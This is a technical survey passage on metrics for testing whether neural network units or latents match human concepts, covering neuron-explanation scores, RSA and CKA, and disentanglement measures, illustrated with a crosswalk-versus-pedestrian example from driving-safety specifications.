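For a dataset of n inputs, the activation vector a lists the unit's activation on each input. The label vector c lists each input's label for the concept, which is either 0 or 1, or the share of human raters who saw the concept in it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost every published way of checking whether a concept name fits a unit is a function of these two vectors. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers 18 metrics from 19 studies.

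Many of the metrics need a yes-or-no activation, so researchers pick a cutoff, for example counting the unit as active on the 5% of inputs where its activation is highest. Let B be the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, U the number where only the unit is active, and L the number where only the concept label is present. Then

recall = B / (B + U)

precision = B / (B + L)

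F1 = 2B / (2B + U + L)

intersection over union (IoU) = B / (B + U + L)

In NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activation as the target, since they want an explanation to predict when the unit is active. Recall is therefore the share of active inputs that contain the concept, which many readers will find the wrong way round. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, treats the latent as a classifier for the concept, which swaps recall and precision. The two conventions are easy to confuse in a safety argument, where a specification has to bound the miss rate. This rate, the share of people for whom the latent is off, is 1 − precision in NeuronEval and 1 − recall in *SynthSAEBench*.

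F1 and IoU each have the same value in both conventions. They always rank names in the same order, because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

Other scores can use the size of the activation. Pearson correlation is

average of (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where σ is the standard deviation. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. AUC is usually the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it, counting ties as half. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on the rest.

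In the crosswalk example, z1 detects paint but scores very well against the label "person in the path". In 1,000 training frames, z1 and the label are both on in 475, only z1 is on in 25 and only the label is on in 25. Recall, precision, F1 and AUC are all 0.95. IoU is 475/525, or about 0.905, AUPRC is about 0.93, and both the correlation and the mean activation difference are 0.9.

### The "pets" neuron

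Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences between scores with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets. The dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

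Recall is perfect for "animal" because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat" because every image of a dog or cat activates it. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for any other concept, because it counts both kinds of mismatch.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

The two sanity tests turn this example into a general check. One starts with the correct concept for a unit and erases half of its positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The other adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad. In both cases the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if this happens for over 90% of units. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated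 units that match their concept perfectly. The results for real units were:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, concept as target | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUC, unit as target | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
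| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC, unit as target | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Only the last five of these passed on both real and simulated units. Most of the others fail because of rare concepts. If a unit perfectly matches a concept found in one input out of 10,000, doubling the labels at random lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.67 and its IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls by only 0.0001, because the labels are still right for nearly all inputs. When the concept is present in at least a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall detects the extra labels.

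This problem doesn't show in the crosswalk example because half of the frames contain a person. If a crosswalk were instead in view in 10% of frames and a person were in the path in 0.1%, always at a crosswalk, z1 would be on in 100 frames for every frame with a person. The AUC, with the concept as target, would still be 0.95 and the mean activation difference would be 0.90, because z1 is off in most of the frames without people. But F1 would be 0.02 and the correlation 0.09, so an engineer who reported only the AUC would miss the problem.

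Even so, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, still uses AUC, assigning each neuron to the concept with the highest score. For two kinds of concept, it required an AUC of at least 0.99 because lower thresholds did not reliably pick out neurons with the specific pattern expected.

Another common practice is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so it can't reveal that a name is too broad. It is popular partly because nobody has to label the inputs on which the unit is inactive. Some studies of language models compute the correlation on an even mix of top-activating and random inputs, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of real units on such samples, compared with 99.9% on the whole dataset.

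### Why passing the tests is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a metric must pass both tests to be reliable, but that passing them is not enough. A score that barely changes when half of the labels are removed is poor at identifying the right name. Cosine similarity passes both tests, yet it depends on the unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out the correct names, while the other metrics were unaffected. Adding a constant doesn't matter to how the network functions, because the next layer's biases can cancel it.

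They also compared metrics on units whose function they already knew, mostly neurons in the final layer of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct names above incorrect ones, so it is probably the best default. They acknowledge that hidden units may behave differently.

A more serious gap is that these tests do little to distinguish the crosswalk latent, z1, from a real detector of people. Erasing half of the "person" labels at random lowers the F1 of z1 from 0.95 to 0.63, and adding random labels lowers it too, but a real detector would react in much the same way. The tests compare a concept with random parts of itself or random additions to it, whereas crosswalk markings are a different concept that overlaps with people. The F1 of z1 for "crosswalk marking" is 1, so a search through possible names would find the right one, but only if somebody had labelled the markings. The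 controls for probes have the same limitation.

Searching for the best match also produces matches by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched each labelled attribute of bird photographs to the autoencoder feature with the highest F1. The best F1 rose with dictionary size even in untrained autoencoders with random weights, because there were more features to choose from. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. In one type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries raised the corrected score, but the matched features responded less reliably when images were edited to change only the matched attribute.

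A low score can be misleading too. Klotz and colleagues give the example of the attribute "striped belly", which may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Neither feature has a high F1 alone, although together they may encode the attribute fully.

### The dataset

All these scores describe a unit on a particular dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score can be from the true one when the inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

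√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) for accuracy

√(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) for AUC

where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. With 10,000 images, a concept present in one out of 1,000 and 95% confidence, these limits are 0.014 for accuracy and 0.43 for AUC. So the metric that is easiest to estimate is one that tells us very little about rare concepts. For IoU, the number that counts is B + U + L, the inputs where the unit is active or the concept is present, which can also be small.

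These limits can support the average claim, but they don't apply if the distribution changes. Yan and colleagues propose a stability check that resamples the dataset many times and records how often the unit gets the same name, but this check doesn't apply to a changed distribution either. If the training footage had no labels for markings, z1 would be named "person in the path" in almost every resample.

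Changing the dataset has much larger effects. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used IoU to name 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two image collections. Sixty neurons got very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model whose top activations suggested song titles in one dataset and something else in each of two others.

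Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled data that resemble the model's training data. This makes sense for describing what a unit does in conditions similar to training, but a safety specification also has to hold in other conditions.

A unit can also respond to a concept close to the intended one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that represent the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to mean roughly "b near the start". A rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out words and word pieces, but its F1 was only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Only 5% of the autoencoder and letter pairs they examined matched closely.

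*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that feature names fit less often on pictures from outside the training distribution, especially in later layers. A model that processes both images and text judged the fit, so some of the drop could come from its errors on unusual pictures.

### Where the labels come from

Annotated datasets are the simplest source of labels, but they limit the possible names to concepts that somebody chose to annotate. Image generators avoid this limit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests a neuron's name by generating pictures from that name and measuring the neuron's average activation on them. A problem arises when researchers compare these pictures with an ordinary dataset and treat every image in it as lacking the concept. Some of those images do contain it, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain, so the label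 vector is already missing some labels. Studies of this kind therefore tend to use metrics whose scores hardly change when labels are missing, and those metrics fail the missing-labels test.

Human raters can label anything they can recognise, but this is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling a full image dataset for one neuron and one name would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Choosing the most informative images and combining ratings statistically cut this to $0.72. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If such errors were random and a concept appeared in one image out of 1,000, a single rater would produce about 150 false positives for every true positive. A unit that matched the concept perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.07 with the rater's labels.

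Across 200 neurons in two vision models, the best of five naming methods reached an average correlation of about 0.19. A correlation of 0.9, like z1's, would have been exceptionally high.

The third source is another model. In the same study, using an image-text model's guesses as a starting point for interpreting the human ratings raised the best method's average correlation on one network from 0.15 to 0.24. The neurons, names and ratings were unchanged. The model's guesses may have corrected some human errors, but the best method had also used this model to choose the names, so some of the agreement came from using the same model for both steps. If a labelling model had learned to associate crosswalks with people, its mistakes would also make z1 look even better.

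## Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment

Some concepts, like the striped belly, are spread over several units, and a probe trained to combine those units might compute part of the concept itself. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) don't require a trained probe or a single unit that matches the concept. They measure how similar the inputs in a set are to each other according to the whole latent vector, and compare this with how similar they are according to human labels or judgments. Each method gives one score for the entire vector, and a single concept may contribute very little to it.

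Neuroscientists developed RSA to compare brain areas, individuals and species, whose neurons don't correspond one to one. Kornblith et al. (2019) proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare the layers of neural networks. Most of the evidence about both methods therefore comes from comparing two networks, and only part of it applies to comparing a network with a concept.

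### RSA: correlating distances

RSA starts by computing the distance between the latents of every pair of inputs:

D_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖

A matching list of distances, H_ij, represents the human concept. With a yes-or-no label, H_ij is 0 if inputs i and j have the same label and 1 if they don't. The score is the correlation between D and H over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. According to *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the usual method is to compute Euclidean distances and then either the Pearson correlation or Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

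In the crosswalk example, z1 puts two frames at distance 1 if only one of them has markings. This distance matches the one from the person labels unless z1 is wrong about exactly one of the two frames, which happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. Each distance is 1 in half of the pairs, so the correlation between them is 1 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.81.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting the latents doesn't change any of the distances, and multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. RSA therefore gives a latent and its opposite the same score, as mutual information does, so z1 would still score 0.81 in a town where it is wrong 95% of the time.

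### CKA: comparing inner products

CKA replaces distances with inner products. Let Z be a matrix with one row per input and one column per latent, and let C be the same kind of matrix for the human side. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes K = ZZᵀ and L = CCᵀ. An entry K_ij is large and positive if inputs i and j differ from the average in the same direction. The score is the normalized inner product of the two matrices:

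CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

This score, linear CKA, ranges from 0 to 1. Other similarity measures, called kernels, can replace the inner product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a common nonlinear kernel gave similar results in most experiments. Nearly everyone now uses the linear version.

They also show that one can get the same number from covariances between columns. With a single concept c, it becomes

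CKA = Σ_k cov(z_k, c)² / (var(c) · √(Σ_k,l cov(z_k, z_l)²))

For z1 alone, CKA is the squared correlation, 0.9² = 0.81. Adding the noise latent z2, with the same variance as z1, leaves the numerator unchanged and multiplies the denominator by √2, so CKA falls to about 0.57. RSA falls to about 0.55 if z2 is a coin flip. Yet the pair contains as much information about people as z1 alone, and a probe would give z2 a weight of 0.

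Because CKA penalizes unrelated latents, it can rank a worse detector above a better one. A perfect latent for people, paired with one noise latent, scores 0.71, below the 0.81 of the paint detector alone. Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car had a latent of 544 numbers. If those numbers were uncorrelated, with equal variance, and one matched people perfectly, CKA against c would be 0.04.

Linear CKA, like RSA, doesn't change under rotations, reflections or a common scaling, but it does change if one rescales a single latent. Multiplying z1 by 10 raises the score of the pair from 0.57 to 0.81, although the next layer could cancel this by dividing one weight by 10. Kornblith and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any full-rank representation with at least as many latents as inputs. Such a score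 would be meaningless with 544 latents and 500 frames. Scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated weighted sums of two sets of variables, are one example. Kornblith and colleagues add that scale is informative, since networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions.

Invariance to rotation is a bigger problem for a safety specification, because the specification relies on a fixed readout. Suppose engineers retrain the encoder, and z1 and z2 swap places. CKA between the old and new latents is exactly 1, but the rule "person if the first latent is on" now reads noise and is wrong half the time.

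### Where the human side comes from

Labels are the simplest source for C, which can have one column for "person in the path" or several columns for several concepts. With several concepts, the score combines them all, and rare ones hardly affect it unless someone rescales the columns, because their labels vary so little. A label that applies to one frame in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a label that applies to half of the frames.

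The alternative is to ask people how similar the inputs look. Raters might score pairs of frames on a scale from 1 to 7, or pick the odd one out of three. Averaging over raters gives a similarity for each pair. RSA can use these similarities once they are converted to distances, and CKA can use them in place of L after centering. The number of pairs grows from 4,950 for 100 frames to almost half a million for 1,000, so these datasets tend to contain few inputs.

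Similarity judgments avoid the need to decide in advance whether a child with one foot off the kerb is in the path. But raters respond to everything they notice, including the weather, the width of the road and whether there is a crosswalk, so an encoder that ignored people altogether could match their judgments quite well. One could tell the raters to consider only danger to pedestrians, but that would be almost the same as asking them for labels.

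### An average over all decoding tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what linear CKA means in terms of readouts. Take two representations of the same M inputs, Z and Y, and a target t that assigns a number to each input. For Z, choose the weights w that maximize

(1/M) tᵀZw − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards a readout Zw that agrees with the target, and the second penalizes large weights. The best choice is w = Zᵀt / (Mb), which weights each latent by its covariance with the target. The same calculation for Y gives a second readout. The inner product of the two readouts measures how well they agree on this target, and it equals

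tᵀ K_Z K_Y t, where K_Z = ZZᵀ / (Mb) and K_Y = YYᵀ / (Mb)

For random targets whose values have unit variance and are uncorrelated between inputs, the average agreement is the trace of K_Z K_Y. Dividing this trace by the square root of the product of the two representations' average agreements with themselves gives linear CKA. Other penalties give other known measures. For example, penalizing the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives CCA.

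The average literally covers all decoding tasks. Even targets set by a coin flip for each frame, with heads as +1 and tails as −1, meet the assumption. Nearly all the tasks in the average are therefore arbitrary labellings that nobody would want to decode, and "person in the path" gets no special weight.

This is why a high CKA between two representations can't vouch for any particular concept. Suppose Z has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and Y is a copy of Z with one direction deleted. In suitable units, the average agreement of Z with itself is 100, that of Y with itself is 99, and that between them is 99. Then

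CKA = 99 / √(100 × 99) ≈ 0.995

If the deleted direction was the only one that encoded people, no linear readout of Y can detect them any more. If that direction had a tenth of the standard deviation of the others, CKA would differ from 1 by less than one millionth. RSA is no more sensitive to the deletion, since correlating squared distances also gives 0.995 when the directions are independent and identically distributed.

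Replacing the direction is even harder to detect than deleting it. Suppose two encoders share 99 directions, and the hundredth tracks people in the first encoder and crosswalk markings in the second. CKA between them is (99 + 0.81)/100, or 0.998, on the training roads, and still 0.99 on roads where people and markings are unrelated. A large drop in CKA after retraining would be a good reason to retest all the readouts, but a score of 0.99 doesn't justify skipping the tests.

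Harvey and colleagues also examine the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of latents remain after the best possible rotation. They prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average disagreement between readouts, but the converse can fail when the two representations differ in many directions. The Procrustes distance is therefore stricter, but it too combines all directions into one number, so deleting one of 100 directions gives a distance of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

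A specification seems to need the worst-case agreement instead of the average, and Harvey and colleagues give a formula for it. The lowest agreement over all targets of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(K_Z K_Y + K_Y K_Z). This can never be above 0, even for two identical representations, because a target that is the same for every input has no covariance with centered latents, so both readouts and their agreement are zero. To be informative, the worst case would have to be taken over a list of meaningful tasks, and Harvey and colleagues mention fixed sets of targets as a possible direction for future work. If the list contains only "person in the path" and Y consists of the labels for it, the agreement reduces to the covariance between the labels and a linear readout of the latents, which is more or less a probe.

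### Features with a large variance

High-variance directions dominate both scores, so the scores depend heavily on which features a network represents with large variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks had a separate output for each feature and learned to report both perfectly on lists they had not seen before.

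The two features were equally important to the task, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. If each feature had one direction to itself and many small directions shared the remaining variance, CKA would be about 0.995 against the easy feature's labels and about 0.10 against the hard feature's, even though a linear readout would get both right every time.

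Comparisons between networks produced odd results for the same reason. With RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar to one another. In some cases, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like others trained on the same hard features.

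Lampinen and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to account for more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature from simpler parts in several ways, each of which produces a different pattern of distances. The bias does not always favour the easy feature. In convolutional networks with shortcut connections (ResNets) trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour faster.

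The hard feature mattered despite its small variance. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the latents along the hard feature's direction, the network's answer for that feature flipped, while its answer for the easy feature stayed the same. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping the answer for the easy one.

A low CKA score is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. A driving model that detected both road markings and people perfectly might have a high CKA with markings and a low one with people, because markings are probably easier to learn. They look much the same everywhere, while people vary in shape, pose and clothing.

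### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, repeated the deletion argument on a real network, the language model BERT. They removed principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance) from its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They compared the resulting CKA difference with the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. It did not exceed this baseline until they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

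The Procrustes distance crossed its threshold at about 85% of components, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA crossed at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%, but it had the opposite defect. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Ding and colleagues also tested whether these measures predict how differently models perform on data from a new distribution. Sometimes they did, but on one set of models none did better than chance.

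CKA can also fall sharply when nothing of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about moving some of the inputs' latents far away in one direction. Let ρ be the fraction of inputs that stay in place, with ρ at most ½. As the others move further away, linear CKA between the original latents and the altered ones approaches

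ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖mean of the unmoved latents‖² / mean of ‖z‖²) · √R

where R is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variance. The altered similarity matrix ends up recording little besides which inputs moved. If a single input ends up far from 9,999 others, the first factor is about 0.0001, so one outlier can bring the whole score close to 0.

One experiment tested CKA on a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes. The researchers moved the latents of one class away from the rest, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved latents dropped almost to 0, although the same linear classifier got over 90% of images right with either set.

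In a second experiment, they retrained the network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could raise CKA between the first and last layers, raise it between all layers, or lower it between all layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also produced networks whose charts of layer-by-layer CKA values looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy still above 85%.

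Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA itself, and that these transformations may never arise in many applications. They urge caution mainly when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet. Similar caution is warranted in safety cases, because the developer has a reason to want a high score. Anyone can raise the CKA between a latent vector and a concept by rescaling latents, as with z1 and z2, without making the car any better at detecting people.

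### Similar inputs and small samples

Two representations can look alike because the inputs have a strong structure. Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of ResNet-18, an image classifier. On 20 small photographs, CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of these two networks, but only 0.95 between those of the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs. Photographs with similar pixels produce similar values in an early layer almost regardless of the weights.

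Their correction computes a similarity matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtracts the part of K that K₀ can predict:

K′ = K − αK₀

with α chosen by least squares. Treating the second network's matrix in the same way and recomputing CKA gave 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the other pair, which is the order one would expect. In a larger test, they checked how often networks trained on two image datasets were clearly more similar than random networks. Averaged over the blocks of the network, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the later blocks no version worked, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes of images.

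The same subtraction could remove a nuisance feature instead of pixel similarity. If K₀ were computed from the labels for crosswalk markings, it would equal the similarity matrix of z1, and subtracting it would leave nothing of z1 to compare with people. Subtracting pixel similarity would be a much weaker correction, because two frames with crosswalks can differ in almost every pixel.

Small samples can also produce high scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated representations is above 0 on average and grows with the ratio of latents to inputs. For two unrelated vectors of 544 uncorrelated latents with equal variance, the average CKA would be about 0.35 on 1,000 frames and 0.84 on 100 frames.

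Comparing one such vector with a single concept gives lower values, but chance still contributes to them. On 100 frames, a vector with no information about people would score about 0.09, and one that included a perfect latent for people would score about 0.11. With 1,000 frames, the values would be about 0.02 and 0.05. This is a particular concern for similarity judgments, because even 100 inputs require thousands of ratings.

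Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling. They randomly reassign the rows of one representation to different inputs, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score and τ is roughly the value that 95% of the shuffled scores stay below. Many studies report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they offer more pairs. For those studies, one has to shuffle the inputs in the same way for every layer and take the best match again each time.

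They applied this to the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score, which measures how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations, kept a correlation with capability near 0.85. So as capability increases, the representations seem to become more similar in which inputs are close together, but much less so in their overall geometry.

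Shuffling tests whether there is any relationship, and z1 is very strongly related to the person labels. Its calibrated score on 1,000 training frames would still be about 0.81.

### When similarity follows from shared function

Despite these problems, people expect similarity scores to reveal what a model does partly because exact similarity has strong consequences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every label that is a function of the input. This result requires exact equality, so it doesn't apply to a CKA of 0.995. Equal information about one task also doesn't imply equal information about the input, since two encoders can support braking equally well and differ in everything irrelevant to braking.

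A more ambitious argument starts from behaviour and tries to derive similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute an embedding f(x) for each input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, and set

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their embeddings and output vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, the embeddings must be linear transformations of each other.

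Two models can output almost the same probabilities and still have dissimilar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models with differently arranged clusters of embeddings, then lengthen the output vectors, which makes both models more confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings stays at about 0.001. In a similar result with real photographs, two training runs of the same classifier had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The average canonical correlation was 0.55.

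The paper then defines a stricter distance, which also compares the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs. If two models are within ε of each other in this distance, the dissimilarity of their embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. This guarantee applies to the paper's own measure of dissimilarity rather than to CKA or RSA, and it is hard to use. The bound is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, so a model with 544 dimensions would need an ε below 0.001. The two photograph classifiers had only two dimensions, which requires an ε below 0.25, but their distance was about 1.55. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks did come closer to each other in both outputs and embeddings.

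*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the most optimistic case, arguing that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task have less room to differ. The paper calls a task hard for a layer if solving it requires many of the layer's units to do something nonlinear that the next layer uses. If two networks match at two adjacent layers up to a linear map plus a constant shift, then every unit that the first network uses in this way at the earlier layer must match an individual unit in the other network, up to scale. If the networks are also minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, a match at the last layer generally forces matches at earlier layers.

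If this is right, the choice of metric matters much less for hard tasks, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest that researchers stop looking for the right one. But they make an exception for raw RSA and CKA, because both depend on how many copies of a unit a network contains. For example, if a network has two uncorrelated latents of equal variance and one of them tracks people, its CKA against the person labels is 0.71. Adding eight more copies of the other latent lowers the score to 0.11 without changing the information in the network. Yamins and Nayebi show how to split each similarity matrix into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that does not. Their theorems apply to the core, but the remainder can dominate the raw score.

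The theorems don't establish whether trained networks and brains are close enough to minimal, or whether training tends to avoid the rare exceptions. They also compare two systems that solve the same task on the same inputs, so agreement between the systems doesn't show that either matches a human concept. Two minimal networks trained on the crosswalk footage could match unit for unit because both detect paint, and both would miss the same people. Their agreement would support a claim about people only if separate evidence showed that one of them tracks people.

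## Disentanglement scores

RSA and CKA give one number for a whole latent vector, so a high score doesn't show which latent belongs in a specification. Disentanglement scores compare each latent with each of several labelled concepts, called factors. In pictures of toy blocks, the factors might be shape, colour and viewing angle. Loosely speaking, latents are disentangled if every factor has its own latent.

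Disentanglement has no universally accepted definition. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three properties that the scores are meant to measure. Latents are modular if each one carries information about at most one factor. They are compact if each factor is encoded in few latents, ideally one. They are informative if they contain enough information to recover the factors.

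Modularity matters most for naming a latent, because a latent that responds to both people and paint shouldn't be named after either. Compactness is often just a convenience. An angle, for instance, is easier to handle as a sine and a cosine in two latents, since a single number would jump at 360 degrees. Carbonneau and colleagues also consider modularity more important than compactness in practice.

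### Computing the scores

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its "disentanglement" is modularity, and its "completeness" is compactness. The name "compactness" avoids confusion with concept completeness, which is a different measure. To compute DCI, one trains a model to predict each factor from all the latents, then measures how much the prediction of factor i relies on latent j, which is the importance R_ij. If the model is a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero), the importance is the size of the weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance reflects how much the latent helps the trees separate the labels.

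With M factors and d latents, let p_ij be the share of latent j's total importance that goes to factor i. The disentanglement of latent j is

D_j = 1 + Σᵢ p_ij log_M p_ij

The sum is a negative entropy, so D_j is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average in which each latent counts in proportion to its total importance. Compactness works the other way round. With q_ij for the share of factor i's importance that falls on latent j,

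C_i = 1 + Σⱼ q_ij log_d q_ij

and the overall score averages over factors. Informativeness is simply how well the model predicts the factors.

The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no trained model. For each factor v, one finds the latent z\* with the most mutual information and the runner-up z°, and computes

MIG = (I(v; z\*) − I(v; z°)) / H(v)

The result is then averaged over factors. The attribute predictability score (SAP) is a similar gap between the two best latents, but it scores each latent by how well it predicts the factor on its own. For a yes-or-no factor, that score is the accuracy of a small decision tree.

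The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is by far the most popular of these scores in research on recovering the true factors behind data. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found 62 papers on this topic from major conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 25 used MCC and two used DCI. *CausalVerse* gives the usual formula:

MCC = (1/M) Σᵢ |corr(vᵢ, z_π(i))|

Here π is the assignment of a different latent to each factor that makes the sum largest. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) both use this score. Some researchers instead match each factor to its best latent, even if several factors share the same one.

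InfoMEC is a newer set of three scores based on information theory, which measure modularity, explicitness (also called informativeness) and compactness. Other scores, including the interventional robustness score, require changing factors in the world and observing how the latents respond.

### What happens when somebody labels the markings

Suppose first that the only labelled factor in the crosswalk example is c, "person in the path". The paint detector z1 has 0.71 of the 1 bit of information in c and the noise latent z2 has none, so MIG is 0.71. All of the importance falls on z1, so its DCI disentanglement is 1. (With one factor the logarithm has base 1 and the formula breaks down, but a latent can't mix factors when there is only one.)

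Now suppose someone labels n, the markings, as well. z1 is the best predictor of both factors, so its importance splits equally between them, and

D = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0

The encoder is the same in both cases, but its disentanglement score has gone from perfect to the lowest possible value. The other scores react in quite different ways:

| Score | Only people labelled | People and markings labelled |
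|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI compactness | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SAP | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| MCC, different latents | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MCC, best match | 0.9 | 0.95 |

MIG rises because it measures compactness, and z1 encodes the markings even better than it encodes people. Anyone who averages MIG over factors would wrongly conclude that labelling the markings had confirmed z1's name. The version of MCC that requires a different latent for each factor falls, because z1 is matched to the markings and people to a noise latent. The version that lets factors share a latent rises, because z1 is counted for both.

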